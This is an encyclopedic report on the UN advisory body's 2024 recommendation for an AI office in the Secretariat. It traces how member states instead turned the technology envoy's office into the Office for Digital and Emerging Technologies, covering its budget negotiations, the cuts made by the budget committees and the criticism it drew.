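# The Proposal for an AI Office in the UN Secretariat

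## The UN advisory body on AI and the coordination problem it described

In September 2024, a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General recommended a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat, the organization's permanent staff. Member states never created an office of that name, but from 1 January 2025 they turned the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy into a permanent Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which covers AI among other subjects. The General Assembly also set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, both of which the experts had proposed. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to ODET's *Key milestones*.

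### How the UN pays for a new office

The UN's 193 member states meet in the General Assembly, and the Secretariat works for them under the Secretary-General, António Guterres since 2017. The UN system also includes 15 specialized agencies, among them ITU, which deals with telecommunications, and UNESCO, which deals with education, science and culture. Each is legally separate, with its own members and budget. The Secretary-General can call their heads to a meeting but cannot give them orders. The General Assembly also has limited authority over them. It approves financial arrangements with the agencies and makes recommendations to them, according to *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary)* by the Permanent Mission of Tanzania to the UN. Any attempt to coordinate the UN system on AI has to deal with these limits.

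*The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) describes two main forms of UN funding. Member states must pay assessed contributions, which depend on the size of their economies and some other factors. Member states, foundations and other donors may also make voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions fund the regular budget, which covers the Secretariat's mandated activities, according to UN-Habitat's *Budget and Finance at the United Nations* (2021). A Secretary-General can therefore open a small office with voluntary money, but it will last only as long as donors keep funding it. Giving the office lasting posts requires money from the regular budget, and therefore a decision of the General Assembly.

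The request goes through two committees. The first is the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ). The Assembly elects its 21 members for three-year terms, and they serve as individuals. They question the Secretary-General's officials and recommend what to approve and what to cut. The Fifth Committee, in which every member state has a seat, then negotiates the outcome, and the Assembly adopts it. The money may still not arrive after the Assembly approves it. Human Rights Watch attributed the UN's current cash shortage largely to the United States withholding billions of dollars in obligatory dues and to China paying late. It said dozens of other countries also pay late or not at all.

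### The technology envoy, 2018 to 2024

The office that became ODET began as a tentative suggestion in the *UN Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies* (2018), where Guterres wrote that he "may consider appointing a Technology Envoy" once a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation had done its work. According to ACABQ's *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), UN officials later told budget experts that the strategy had already indicated his intention to appoint one, which is firmer than what he wrote. The strategy was cautious about new structures. Guterres described work on new technologies as part of carrying out existing UN mandates, and expressly not as a new mandate.

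The panel reported in June 2019 and listed possible jobs for an envoy. According to the UN's *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, these included "light-touch coordination" of outside groups, coordination of UN entities' technology work, and advice to the Secretary-General. All three reappeared five years later in the proposal for an AI office. Guterres responded to the panel on 11 June 2020 with a Road Map, which the UN summarizes in *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*. He promised an envoy who would advise the UN's senior leadership and act as a "first port of call" for governments, companies and civil society. He also planned an advisory body on AI with members from several sectors, as IISD noted in *Digital Cooperation Must Connect, Respect, Protect*, but took more than three years to set it up.

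The envoy's office had a poor start. The United Nations announced the appointment on 22 January 2021 in *Secretary-General Appoints Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile as Envoy on Technology* (2021). Within days Guterres put Hochschild on leave while investigators looked into accusations by three women of harassment and abuse of authority, according to Reuters' *UN chief puts technology envoy on leave over harassment inquiry* (2021). PassBlue's *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be Underway* (2021) reported that the UN decided in December not to renew his contract and that he appealed. Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, an assistant secretary-general, was acting envoy until June 2022, when Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill, as the United Nations reported in *Highlights of the Noon Briefing by Stephane Dujarric* (2022). Gill, a former Indian ambassador to the Conference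 on Disarmament, had been executive director and co-lead of the 2018–2019 panel that outlined the envoy's job.

The office was small, and donors paid for its core posts, including the envoy's own. It received $5.27 million in voluntary contributions between January 2021 and November 2024, according to figures obtained by ACABQ. More than three-fifths of that came from the European Union and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy. At the end of November 2024, the staff list had nine people, including three junior professional officers, and two vacancies.

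### The Advisory Body

Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence on 26 October 2023, for twelve months. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Carme Artigas and James Manyika chaired it. The terms of reference, printed at the back of the body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), called for 38 people from governments, companies, civil society and universities, plus a "member Secretary". All of them served in their personal capacity.

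Under those terms, the members were to produce a first report by the end of 2023 on the options for governing AI internationally, and a second by 31 August 2024 that could go as far as detailed recommendations for a new international agency. They were also to avoid duplicating existing forums and to "fully respect current UN structures". A group trying to work within both the broad mandate and these limits could be expected to propose something like a light office inside the Secretariat.

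The Advisory Body also had a conflict of interest, disclosed in its own annexes, because some of the people who made the case for a coordinating office already did coordinating work. The terms of reference placed the group's small, donor-funded secretariat in the technology envoy's office, and Gill, the envoy, was himself a member. The group then recommended more central capacity on AI, next to the Secretary-General, where Gill's office already was. However, Recommendation 7, the proposal for the AI office, did not name his office as the one to expand, and he was one of 39 members.

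The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (December 2023) stopped just short of proposing such an office. It stated that form should follow function and declined to propose any single model. It listed seven functions that one institution or a network could carry out, in rising order of institutional "hardness": regular scientific assessment of where AI is heading; work on compatible rules; work on standards; the use of AI for economic and social benefit; shared computing power and data; monitoring risks and responding to emergencies; and compliance with agreed norms.

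Coordination among existing international bodies is not one of the seven functions, but it is listed in a table of fifteen subfunctions as something the UN could put in place within six to twelve months. Earlier, in their discussion of principles, the members wrote that existing institutions were not enough and that "new horizontal coordination and supervisory functions" should go to "a new organizational structure". They did not say whether that structure belonged in the Secretariat. They had therefore suggested a coordinating body, though not the AI office itself, nine months before the final report. Recommendation 7 in that report proposed the office but gave it no supervisory power.

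In its feedback on the interim report, written after the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in March 2024, the US government called any proposal for new processes, panels, funds or mechanisms premature. It argued that AI is a general-purpose technology whose risks depend on where people use it. The Food and Agriculture Organization should therefore look at AI in food security and the World Meteorological Organization at AI in weather forecasting, and governments should strengthen these bodies wherever someone could show a gap. The US government thus counted as a strength the same specialization of UN agencies that the Advisory Body saw as a source of the coordination problem. It also wanted the final report to carry a disclaimer that its contents were expert analysis and not a recommendation for action in UN negotiations.

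Between its two reports, the Advisory Body held, by its own count, 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects with more than 500 experts, more than 40 sessions with governments, UN entities and other groups, and three full meetings in New York, Geneva and Singapore. It also received over 250 written submissions. Some organizations asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth", which goes beyond coordination. The envoy's office also surveyed experts on AI risk in May 2024 and got 348 answers from people in 68 countries. Of these respondents, 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially worse or more widespread within 18 months. These figures are better evidence of the effort put into consultation than of world opinion. The office drew the survey's invitation list from its own networks and the members', then added people suggested by respondents. Although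 half the respondents held non-Western nationalities, 57 per cent of the whole sample lived in the UN's Western group of countries.

The members finished the final report in under three months and published it as a "majority consensus". They affirmed that they broadly agreed with it, but they did not have to endorse every point, and their employers did not endorse it. The annexes list members, meetings and survey results but no votes or dissents, so the report does not show how many of the 39 members wanted an AI office, or how strongly.

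### Three gaps

The diagnosis in *Governing AI for Humanity* has three parts: gaps in representation, in coordination and in implementation.

To measure representation, the members checked which of the UN's 193 member states were party to seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, a G7 ministers' statement and the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven, while 118 countries were party to none. Those 118 include 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

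The choice of sample partly accounts for the imbalance. Only G7 members could score seven out of seven, because one of the seven items was a G7 statement. The count excludes regional agreements and anything that the European Union or African Union signed on a country's behalf. It also excludes the UN's own texts, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which is reasonable for a study of what happens outside the UN but makes the imbalance look larger. The Advisory Body conceded that several of the initiatives were open to new members, but doubted that enough countries would join quickly enough. Still, an imbalance between no Western states and 48 African ones is too large for a different choice of seven documents to remove.

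The coordination gap was the one most relevant to the AI office. Outside the UN, standards bodies, research efforts and groups of governments had no common mechanism for working together. Within the UN, each entity had approached AI from its own specialty, with no overall strategy. Their contacts in national governments were just as specialized, since UNESCO deals with education, science and culture ministries and ITU with telecommunications ministries. The members cited a February 2024 survey of 57 UN entities, 44 of which replied, that found 50 documents on AI governance. They also counted 27 general UN instruments that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and 29 specifically about AI, none of them binding.

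The list of documents shows that UN agencies are active on AI and that their work is scattered, but it is less clear whether it shows harm. The advisory body's members wrote that such gaps "invite overlaps", though the list cannot establish that two agencies gave a government conflicting advice or that money was wasted.

The advisory body wrote least about implementation. Its members argued that governments and companies had made many commitments, but that there was little follow-up to make sure they kept them and poorer countries had few resources to act on them. They found no global fund large enough for building AI capacity, and estimated that $350 million to $1 billion a year was needed, including in-kind contributions from companies.

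### The coordination groups that already existed

When ACABQ asked in late 2024 what arrangements the UN already had for digital technology, officials listed five.

| Group | Founded | Members | Secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Executives Board for Coordination | 1946 | Heads of the UN, 12 funds and programmes, 15 specialized agencies and 3 related organizations | Its own |
| High-level Committee on Programmes | 2000 | Senior policy and programme staff of the Board's member organizations | None listed separately |
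| UN Group on the Information Society | 2006 | 39 agencies | ITU, with UNCTAD, UNDP and UNESCO in rotation (extrabudgetary) |
| Inter-agency task team on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals | 2015 | 47 UN bodies | UNCTAD, jointly with the Secretariat's economic and social affairs department |
| Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence | 2020 | Open to interested members and observers of the High-level Committee on Programmes | ITU and UNESCO (extrabudgetary) |

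(UNCTAD is the UN's trade and development conference, UNDP its development programme; "extrabudgetary" means money from outside the regular budget.)

The Chief Executives Board has the reach a coordinator would need, but its remit is the entire UN system, not AI in particular. The working group's job was to bring together the ethical and technical sides of the UN's AI work, which is close to what the Advisory Body wanted. But two specialized agencies ran it with extrabudgetary money, and the terms of reference that officials showed to ACABQ were still a draft. Within the Secretary-General's own staff, only an envoy's office had the task of coordinating the AI work, and its nine people had to cover all of digital technology.

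Officials told ACABQ that no existing entity had a broad enough mandate to coordinate digital work across the system. ACABQ was not fully persuaded, and wanted a comprehensive mapping of the existing groups and the gaps between them. The envoy's office had run a mapping exercise with the Department of Economic and Social Affairs in 2021, in which more than 40 UN entities submitted over 500 entries on their digital activities. That exercise listed projects but did not test whether the five groups were failing at their job, and the Advisory Body did not attempt such a test either.

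Six of the advisory body's seven recommendations proposed initiatives that someone would have to run: an international scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network for developing capacity, a global fund, and a framework for AI training data. The seventh proposed an AI office to support them.

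## What Recommendation 7 proposed in September 2024

Recommendation 7 of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's final report, published on 19 September 2024, proposed an AI office in the UN Secretariat. The proposal takes up about three of the report's hundred or so pages. The report described the office as the "glue" for its other six proposals. The office would support the scientific panel, the policy dialogue, the standards exchange and the capacity network, and also, "to the extent required", the global fund and the data framework. It would keep in touch with technology companies, civil society and universities about new issues in AI. It would also advise the Secretary-General on AI and coordinate with other parts of the UN so that the whole organization responded together. The mandate did not allow the office to make rules, inspect AI systems or give instructions to a government, a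 company or another UN body.

### The design

The Advisory Body proposed placing the office under the Secretary-General so that AI would not belong to any one agency. Its members expected AI to reach into every area of life in ways they could not predict, and they considered ITU or UNESCO too specialised a starting point. UN agencies would lend some of the staff, and the Advisory Body named ITU, UNESCO, UNCTAD, UNDP, the UN human rights office and the United Nations University as possible lenders. The office was to draw first on resources and functions that the UN already had. Where necessary it would work as a "hub and spoke", with a small centre connecting bodies that had the expertise. It was to focus on civilian uses of AI.

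The members did not say how many people the office would need, what it would cost, or whether donors or the regular budget would pay for it. They considered it an advantage that the UN already had agreed funding and administrative procedures. This is only partly true, because an office in the Secretariat needs no founding treaty, but lasting posts would still have to go through the two budget committees.

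### The first year's work

The Advisory Body was more specific about tasks, listing "possible functions and first-year deliverables" in a box. Most of them were tied to the other recommendations.

| Proposal | What the office would do |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Help recruit the members and support their work |
| Policy dialogue | Service the meetings, starting with risk thresholds and safety frameworks |
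| Standards exchange | Support ITU and the standards bodies ISO, IEC and IEEE in setting it up |
| Capacity network | Define its aims, governance and partnerships, with an initial focus on public officials and social entrepreneurs |
| Global fund | Design it and consult governments, companies and civil society, aiming to fund first projects within six months; publish a yearly list of investment priorities |
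| Data framework | No task listed |

The proposal lists no task for the data framework, probably because the members wanted an existing body, such as the UN's trade law commission, to start that process. It is unclear whether the six-month target for the fund runs from when governments set up the fund or from when they set up the office. The office could design the fund but could not supply its money.

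The office would also draw up a classification of governance risks, a review of AI policies around the world and a map of the organizations involved. It would help train diplomats. It would report to member states every quarter and sometimes present its work in person. A steering committee, which the office would lead jointly with ITU, UNCTAD, UNESCO and other UN entities, would review progress every three months. The office was supposed to be light, but it would have eight reports or reviews a year in addition to its other work.

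The policy dialogue illustrates what the office could and could not have done. Suppose governments wanted to compare their rules on risk thresholds and safety frameworks. A risk threshold is a level of danger at which an AI developer has to add safeguards or stop, and a safety framework sets out what the developer will do at each level. The office would arrange a session alongside an existing UN meeting in New York or Geneva. Its staff could draw on their policy review to identify which governments already had such rules, and on the scientific panel's reports to explain what was known about the dangers. Governments would present their approaches in one part of the session, and companies and civil society would contribute in another. The staff could then record where the definitions matched and suggest which organization should follow up.

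The office would then have to rely on others. A government could ignore a threshold that most other governments favoured. A company could refuse to share its test results, and even for serious AI incidents the Advisory Body proposed only voluntary sharing. ITU or UNESCO could decline the follow-up work. The session might still be useful to a government that had no AI specialists and did not belong to any of the smaller groups already having this discussion. That government could learn in one place what other countries required, and object if the rules did not suit it.

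### The argument for keeping it small

The members favored a single office partly because they expected it to have lower overheads and transaction costs than several organizations each supporting one of the new bodies. This is plausible, since the same few people could organize meetings, recruit experts and deal with governments for all the bodies. But the members gave no cost estimate for either arrangement, and the saving depends on how many of the bodies governments agree to create. It would be small if they created only two. An agency that lends the office an AI specialist would also have to do without that person or pay for a replacement.

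The Advisory Body's other argument was political. It reported that member states had not yet shown much appetite for "an expensive new organization", and it wanted something achievable within a year. It published no count of governments' positions, but *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) gave some evidence for the claim. Lynch had seen the paper in which the United States called new UN mechanisms premature. The United States accepted that the UN had a unique role in building consensus on AI, but not that it should be at the centre of governments' work on it.

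This evidence also counts against the small office. The US government was sceptical of new UN processes whatever they cost, so a modest budget would not have answered its objection. The argument from governments' appetite shows at most that they would resist an office less than an agency.

The Advisory Body was already proposing a small office six months before its final report. Lynch also reviewed its presentation to member states on 25 March 2024, which included a "small, agile" AI office in the Secretariat to lay the groundwork for the other reforms. The members were more ambitious about the global fund, for which they wanted $10 billion in start-up money.

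A further aim, that the UN should "speak with one voice" on AI, is harder to reconcile with the office's design. The office could draft a common position and persuade the agencies to accept it, but it could not make them keep to it.

### Why the report did not recommend an agency

Guterres had seemed open to something much stronger in 2023, when he said he would react favourably to a new UN agency for AI (Lederer, 2024, *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance of artificial intelligence*). He suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model. The Advisory Body was free to propose an agency, but decided against one for the time being because its members thought nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce.

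The Advisory Body considered the IAEA an imperfect model for AI. The agency rests on a bargain in which countries share the peaceful benefits of nuclear energy in exchange for guarantees that it will not be used to make more weapons. The Advisory Body argued that this works partly because nuclear energy depends on specific materials and well-defined processes, and because states control much of what is needed. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide. AI, by contrast, is a vague term with a very wide range of uses, companies as well as states hold its most powerful capabilities, and AI weapons are likely to be inexpensive and easy to hide. Civil aviation was also an imperfect model, because it has an established network of national regulators and a clear line between civilian and military aircraft, whereas general-purpose AI has no clear line between civilian and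 military uses.

These differences are reasons not to copy the IAEA, but they do not rule out other kinds of agency, and the members did not claim otherwise. The members listed functions that a future agency might have: setting safety standards, monitoring systems that could threaten international peace, investigating incidents, checking that countries kept their obligations, coordinating emergency responses and promoting peaceful uses.

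They also named three developments that might justify starting a formal process:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which the members said was not present in the systems of the time

Read literally, the first of these would be easy to meet, because it requires only the "prospect" of uncontrollable systems, and some of the people the Advisory Body consulted already feared human extinction. The members did not define any of the three in measurable terms or say who would decide that one had occurred. Member states would decide whether to begin. The members also warned that, because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, a response that waits for a threat to emerge may come too late. They proposed a "watching brief",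 which offered little to a government that wanted an agency ready before a crisis. Under it, the scientific panel could commission research on the question, and governments could share information about incidents at the policy dialogue.

Artigas, the Advisory Body's co-chair, gave a different reason in November 2024 (Burleigh, 2024, *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn’t want an international agency for AI*). She argued that the Geneva Convention already covered AI in defence, that the World Intellectual Property Organization already covered intellectual property, and that a new body would require a huge reorganization. Her examples are fair for those subjects, but neither the convention nor the organization was set up to check whether an advanced AI system is under control, and the final report treated that kind of risk as a possible reason for an agency. *Global AI Governance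 and the United Nations* argues more broadly that a single agency would struggle with such varied issues and with members whose political values diverge, so the UN should start AI initiatives within its existing agencies.

Some members wanted to keep the option of an agency open. Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, an international lawyer on the Advisory Body, said in Silicon Republic's *UN AI body* that plans for an agency with enforcement functions "should continue to be discussed". Gill, the technology envoy, told reporters at the launch that the UN did not need one for now but the group was not ruling it out permanently, according to Lederer.

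### Objections to the office

Several critics responded to a draft dated 7 July 2024, which leaked before the final version. Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, wrote for the think tank CEPA that the proposals looked like a "power grab" by UN headquarters. She argued that they ignored extensive AI work by specialized agencies that were more open than the Secretary-General's headquarters. She also found it suspicious that the core proposals had appeared in drafts of the Global Digital Compact, a digital agreement governments were then negotiating, while the Advisory Body was still debating them.

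Her account of the timing is right, but a simpler explanation is that the Advisory Body had presented its ideas to member states on 25 March, a week before the date on an early draft of the compact, and Gill was working on both. But the rivalry with the agencies was real. Diplomatic sources told Lynch of a "turf war" in which ITU and UNESCO said they were already doing what the envoy proposed.

Artigas addressed this complaint at a press conference in Geneva on 27 August, recorded in the United Nations' *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024). She said the Advisory Body wanted to create mechanisms for bringing together the people who could solve a problem, not to do the agencies' work. The steering committee in the final report would have protected the agencies better than this assurance, because it would have made ITU, UNCTAD and UNESCO joint leaders of the effort.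 It would also have taken up more of their time, which is a drawback if they were already doing the work.

Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint for AI*, also responded to the leaked draft. He saw in it a "superstructure" over work already going on elsewhere, and argued that smaller groups of like-minded countries had moved faster than 193 governments could. But he accepted that an AI office might help to align UN bodies and reach outside groups, provided that it facilitated and did not make policy. The mandate in the final report largely meets that condition. His "superstructure" objection applies better to some of the bodies that the office would have served. The standards exchange, for example, was still supposed to debate and evaluate standards that other organizations had written, as well as keep a register of them.

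GPD, a group that follows digital policy and human rights, raised a concern about access in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024). It expected the office to be in New York and to build on the technology envoy's office. The UN's scattered forums, despite their faults, give groups outside government several places to be heard, and one central office might be less open. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, made a similar point to Lynch about the concentration of functions in the Secretary-General's office. The members could point to promises of consultation, since outreach was a third of the mandate and the dialogues would take contributions from outside government, but the recommendation gave no outside group a seat or a right to attend.

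GPD also found the final report too timid, calling it more of a "plug-in" than the ambitious intervention that the interim report had promised. It thought the members had moved from aligning countries' rules on the basis of human rights towards filling gaps in the existing patchwork. This criticism is compatible with its complaint about centralization, since an office can centralize meetings and processes without gaining any power over rules. The members defended their proposal as what the UN could realistically do, and expected that more authority would be needed if the risks grew.

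Timcke (2024) argues in *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's “Governing AI for Humanity”* that leaving out weapons was a significant error, given what had happened on battlefields in the past decade. In their March presentation, the members had suggested that governments could discuss limits on military AI in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. But a separate forum does not solve the problem the members raised when they discussed aviation. If nobody can easily separate civilian from military uses of general-purpose AI, an office that focuses on civilian uses will keep encountering military ones.

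In remarks published by the United Nations, Guterres said he fully supported the recommendations, including the AI office. Just before the summit, Ermert wrote in *UN enters the game as a global AI governance platform* that an office reporting directly to the Secretary-General was probably going too far for some member states. The latest published draft of the compact included the scientific panel, the dialogue and a fund, but did not explicitly mention an AI office.

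## How the General Assembly created the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, September to December 2024

On 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its report, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a longer agreement, the Pact for the Future. In paragraph 72 of the Compact, they asked Guterres to propose an office for digital coordination in general, but they did not create an AI office. Three months later, that request led to ODET.

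### What governments asked for

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* covers digital technology outside the military domain, from internet access to online safety, and AI is the last of its five objectives. In paragraph 56, governments committed to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the technology's impacts, risks and opportunities. They also agreed to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held alongside existing UN meetings, for governments and "all relevant stakeholders". They left the details of both to later negotiations, to be led by one developed and one developing country.

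Governments adopted weaker versions of the Advisory Body's other proposals. They called on standards organizations to work together but did not set up a standards exchange. They encouraged partnerships to train people in AI but did not create a network to connect them. They asked a UN commission on science and technology to form a working group on data governance. Instead of creating a global fund, they asked Guterres for voluntary financing options that took the Advisory Body's recommendation into account. An office designed as Recommendation 7 proposed would therefore have had two new AI bodies to support instead of six.

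In paragraph 72, quoted in full in the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10*, governments asked the Secretary-General to consult them and then submit a proposal for a new office during the Assembly session that ran to September 2025. The office would be "building on and incorporating the activities and resources of" the technology envoy's office. It would "facilitate system-wide coordination" and work closely with existing mechanisms. Governments wanted the proposal to detail the office's functions, structure, location, resources and staffing, and how they would renew its mandate.

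This wording named the envoy's office as the one to build on, a choice Recommendation 7 had left open. But it only requested a proposal, so the Assembly still had to decide separately whether to create and fund the new office.

### Whether Recommendation 7 led to the office

The digital office had been in the negotiations for months, so it was not the Advisory Body's AI office with a wider subject, as the dates alone might suggest. Sweden and Zambia, whose ambassadors led the talks, published a first full draft on 1 April 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, the draft recommended that the Assembly establish a dedicated office in the Secretariat to coordinate digital and emerging technology. The Secretary-General would work out its functions, structure, resources and staffing, including a liaison presence in Geneva. The draft also included a scientific panel on AI and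 an annual dialogue.

The plan for an office was probably quite new then. In May 2023 Guterres had instead suggested a yearly Digital Cooperation Forum to help existing digital bodies work together and reduce duplication. The outline that Sweden and Zambia published in February 2024 had items on coordination and on building on existing mechanisms, but Digital Watch's summary of it mentions no office.

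Between April and September, the language became more cautious. The draft recommendation to establish an office became a request for a proposal, to follow consultations with member states. The word "location" replaced the mention of Geneva. The final text also required information on "mandate renewal", which would have allowed governments to limit how long the office would exist.

It is harder to establish who wanted these changes. The US government had called new UN mechanisms premature that spring, which fits the more cautious wording but does not prove that American negotiators were behind it. Outside government, Global Partners Digital asked negotiators not to pre-empt the Advisory Body, which was still consulting. Its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) also called for the UN to assess the effects on human rights before setting up any new body, a condition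 that would have applied to the digital office.

The Compact as a whole was contested. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, more than ten states objected under the "silence procedure", which treats a text as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline. On the day of adoption, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact against UN intervention in countries' domestic affairs, with support from Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria. Neither episode is good evidence of opposition to the office itself, since states could object to any part of the Compact and the Russian amendment concerned the UN's powers in general.

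Recommendation 7 was published too late to have put an office into the Compact, but the two plans were not independent, given the Advisory Body's March presentation and Gill's part in both processes. Galceran (2024) points out that the idea of a Compact and its main pillars came from the Secretary-General's office, not from member states. The most likely explanation is that Guterres and his advisers wanted more central capacity on technology, and governments received that idea through both plans.

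Later documents fit this explanation. In the Compact, governments cited the Advisory Body in connection with the fund but not with the office. When UN officials explained the office's history to ACABQ, they traced it from Guterres's 2018 technology strategy to the Compact without mentioning the Advisory Body.

### The Secretary-General's request

The day before member states adopted the Compact, the Secretariat notified them that five paragraphs of the Compact would cost money. Guterres had almost a year to submit his proposal but sent it after seven weeks, on 8 November 2024, as part of a budget request for the whole Pact. Officials defended the hurry by citing deadlines in the Compact, including one in 2025 for the report on financing AI capacity.

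As ACABQ summarized the request, the office would have five functions:

- advise the UN's senior leadership on trends in technology
- act as an advocate and contact point for digital cooperation
- facilitate policy dialogue between governments, companies and civil society
- strengthen coordination on technology across the UN system
- support the follow-up to the Compact

Officials described the first three as the envoy's existing work. Coordination was not really new either, since the envoy had been leading it for the 2020 Road Map. The main addition was the Compact, including its commitments on AI in paragraph 56.

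During the consultations, member states asked for the office's name and mandate to be flexible enough to cover future technologies. They wanted explicit references to "emerging technologies" and to building capacity in technologies "such as artificial intelligence" in poorer countries. ACABQ asked what an emerging technology was and learned that the UN has no single definition. The office could therefore work on AI as much as it liked, but its staff would have to divide their time between AI and everything else in the Compact, and none of the sixteen job titles in the request mentioned AI.

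| Proposed unit | Location | Posts to convert | New posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Under-Secretary-General | New York | 3 | 3 |
| United Nations System Coordination Unit | Geneva | 1 | 2 |
| Policy, Research and Support Section | New York, with one new post in Geneva | 2 | 5 |
| Total | | 6 | 10 |

The six posts to be converted would move from donor funding to the regular budget. All came from the envoy's office, and they included the envoy's job, at the rank of Under-Secretary-General. The new posts ranged from a director to an administrative assistant. Guterres asked for $2.69 million for 2025 and expected to need $3.44 million in 2026. The 2025 figure was lower largely because he budgeted for only half the cost of the new posts in their first year. Staff posts made up about 86 per cent of the 2025 request. The largest remaining items were travel ($139,000) and consultants ($110,600).

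Officials argued that the office would give small delegations one place to go and UN agencies an "honest broker". The point about small delegations is convincing, because a government with a few diplomats in New York cannot easily follow digital policy in a dozen organizations. The Geneva unit would put staff close to ITU and other agencies. Delegations broadly agreed on a presence in both New York and Geneva, and some also wanted one in the global South.

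### The cuts

ACABQ's main concern was duplication. Officials themselves listed a dozen bodies that already worked on digital cooperation, from the International Labour Organization to the World Health Organization. They replied that the Compact did not aim at centralization, and that ODET would concentrate on "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight". That should have reassured agencies that feared a new superior, but it did not settle whether the UN needed another coordinator, since an office without authority over other bodies can still duplicate existing coordination meetings. ACABQ therefore asked for the mapping of existing groups and gaps.

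In its report of 16 December, ACABQ supported all six conversions and recommended against all ten new posts "at this stage". It noted the large increase in the policy section and wanted a better explanation of what the staff there would do, including for member states. It proposed a phased approach, in which the office would start with the converted posts and the Secretary-General would present a reassessment in the next budget. That reassessment was to cover a presence in the UN's regional economic commissions. ACABQ also recommended cutting the budgets for consultants and travel by 10 per cent each.

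ACABQ supported none of the ten posts requested for the digital office and seven of the 22 new posts that Guterres had requested under the Pact for the UN's political affairs department. It recommended a phased approach for both.

The cuts severely affected the task for which governments had requested the office. They left the coordination unit in Geneva with only one of its three planned posts, that of team leader. ACABQ had a reasonable argument for waiting, because nobody had shown exactly which gaps the unit would fill. But a single official would struggle to show what a properly staffed unit could do, and the Secretary-General would need that evidence when he asked for more posts.

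The Fifth Committee took up the request in mid-December, days before its session was due to end, and agreed as an exception to work from an English-only version of ACABQ's report. The European Union's representative complained about the missing translations. The British delegate was disappointed by the proposed reductions, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Support Proposed Funding to Implement Pact for Future*. The US delegate regretted the report's late introduction but did not want the decision deferred, and called the Pact and its annexes "very significant agreements".

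The American statement contrasts with the same administration's scepticism about new UN mechanisms for AI a few months earlier. The administration may have found it easier to accept a digital office built from an existing one, or it may have been defending a package it had already agreed to. The published summary of the debate contains no comment from either delegation on ODET specifically. On the Pact, only the British delegation objected to cuts, although the summary's headline describes delegates as "opposing any cuts".

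### What the Assembly approved

The Fifth Committee kept all of ACABQ's cuts to the office. In section X of resolution 79/258, *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for 2025* (2024), the UN General Assembly endorsed ACABQ's advice without adding "subject to the provisions of the present resolution", a phrase it often uses that lets it restore some of the money. It used the phrase elsewhere in the same resolution, for example when it approved the Secretary-General's full request for Palestine refugees.

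The UN General Assembly approved the establishment of ODET in a single sentence that did not list its functions or set an end date. It placed the office in the part of the budget for overall policymaking, direction and coordination. It converted the six posts from 1 January 2025 and provided $1,543,000 for the office, 43 per cent less than Guterres had requested. The money was to come from the contingency fund, which pays for mandates that arise after the Secretary-General has drafted the budget. A further $176,900 for the Compact went to UNCTAD, mainly to support the data governance working group.

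Guterres requested $8.5 million for the Pact and the Compact together. About $4.6 million was approved, with $2.9 million for the Pact and $1.72 million for the Compact. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.72 Billion Budget for 2025* compares the full request with only the Pact's $2.9 million. ODET's share of the UN's regular budget for 2025 was about 0.04 per cent.

UN pages also give different dates for the decision. The correct date is 24 December 2024, when the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote at its 55th plenary meeting, according to the UN General Assembly's own record. ODET's launch announcement, the United Nations' *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025), also uses this date. The United Nations page about paragraph 72 gives 31 December, probably because the UN issued the printed document that day. UN ODET's home page gives 1 January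 2025 as the date the Assembly established the office, but that was the day the office began work.

### How the new office differed from the proposal

ODET started as the envoy's office with a new name, an additional task and more secure funding. The six converted posts match the six core staff on the envoy's list from the end of November. The regular budget now provided roughly as much as donors had given that office on average since 2021, about $1.4 million a year. Officials told ACABQ that existing agreements with donors might continue or end and that ODET would seek more voluntary funding, but the core posts no longer depended on donations.

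This was a mixed result for the proposed AI office. ODET had a core of lasting posts, but its subject was much wider than that of the office proposed in Recommendation 7, and its work on AI came mainly from following up on the Compact. The launch announcement described this follow-up as a key focus, "including its decisions on AI governance". The Assembly did not assign ODET to run the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue, whose terms governments had yet to negotiate.

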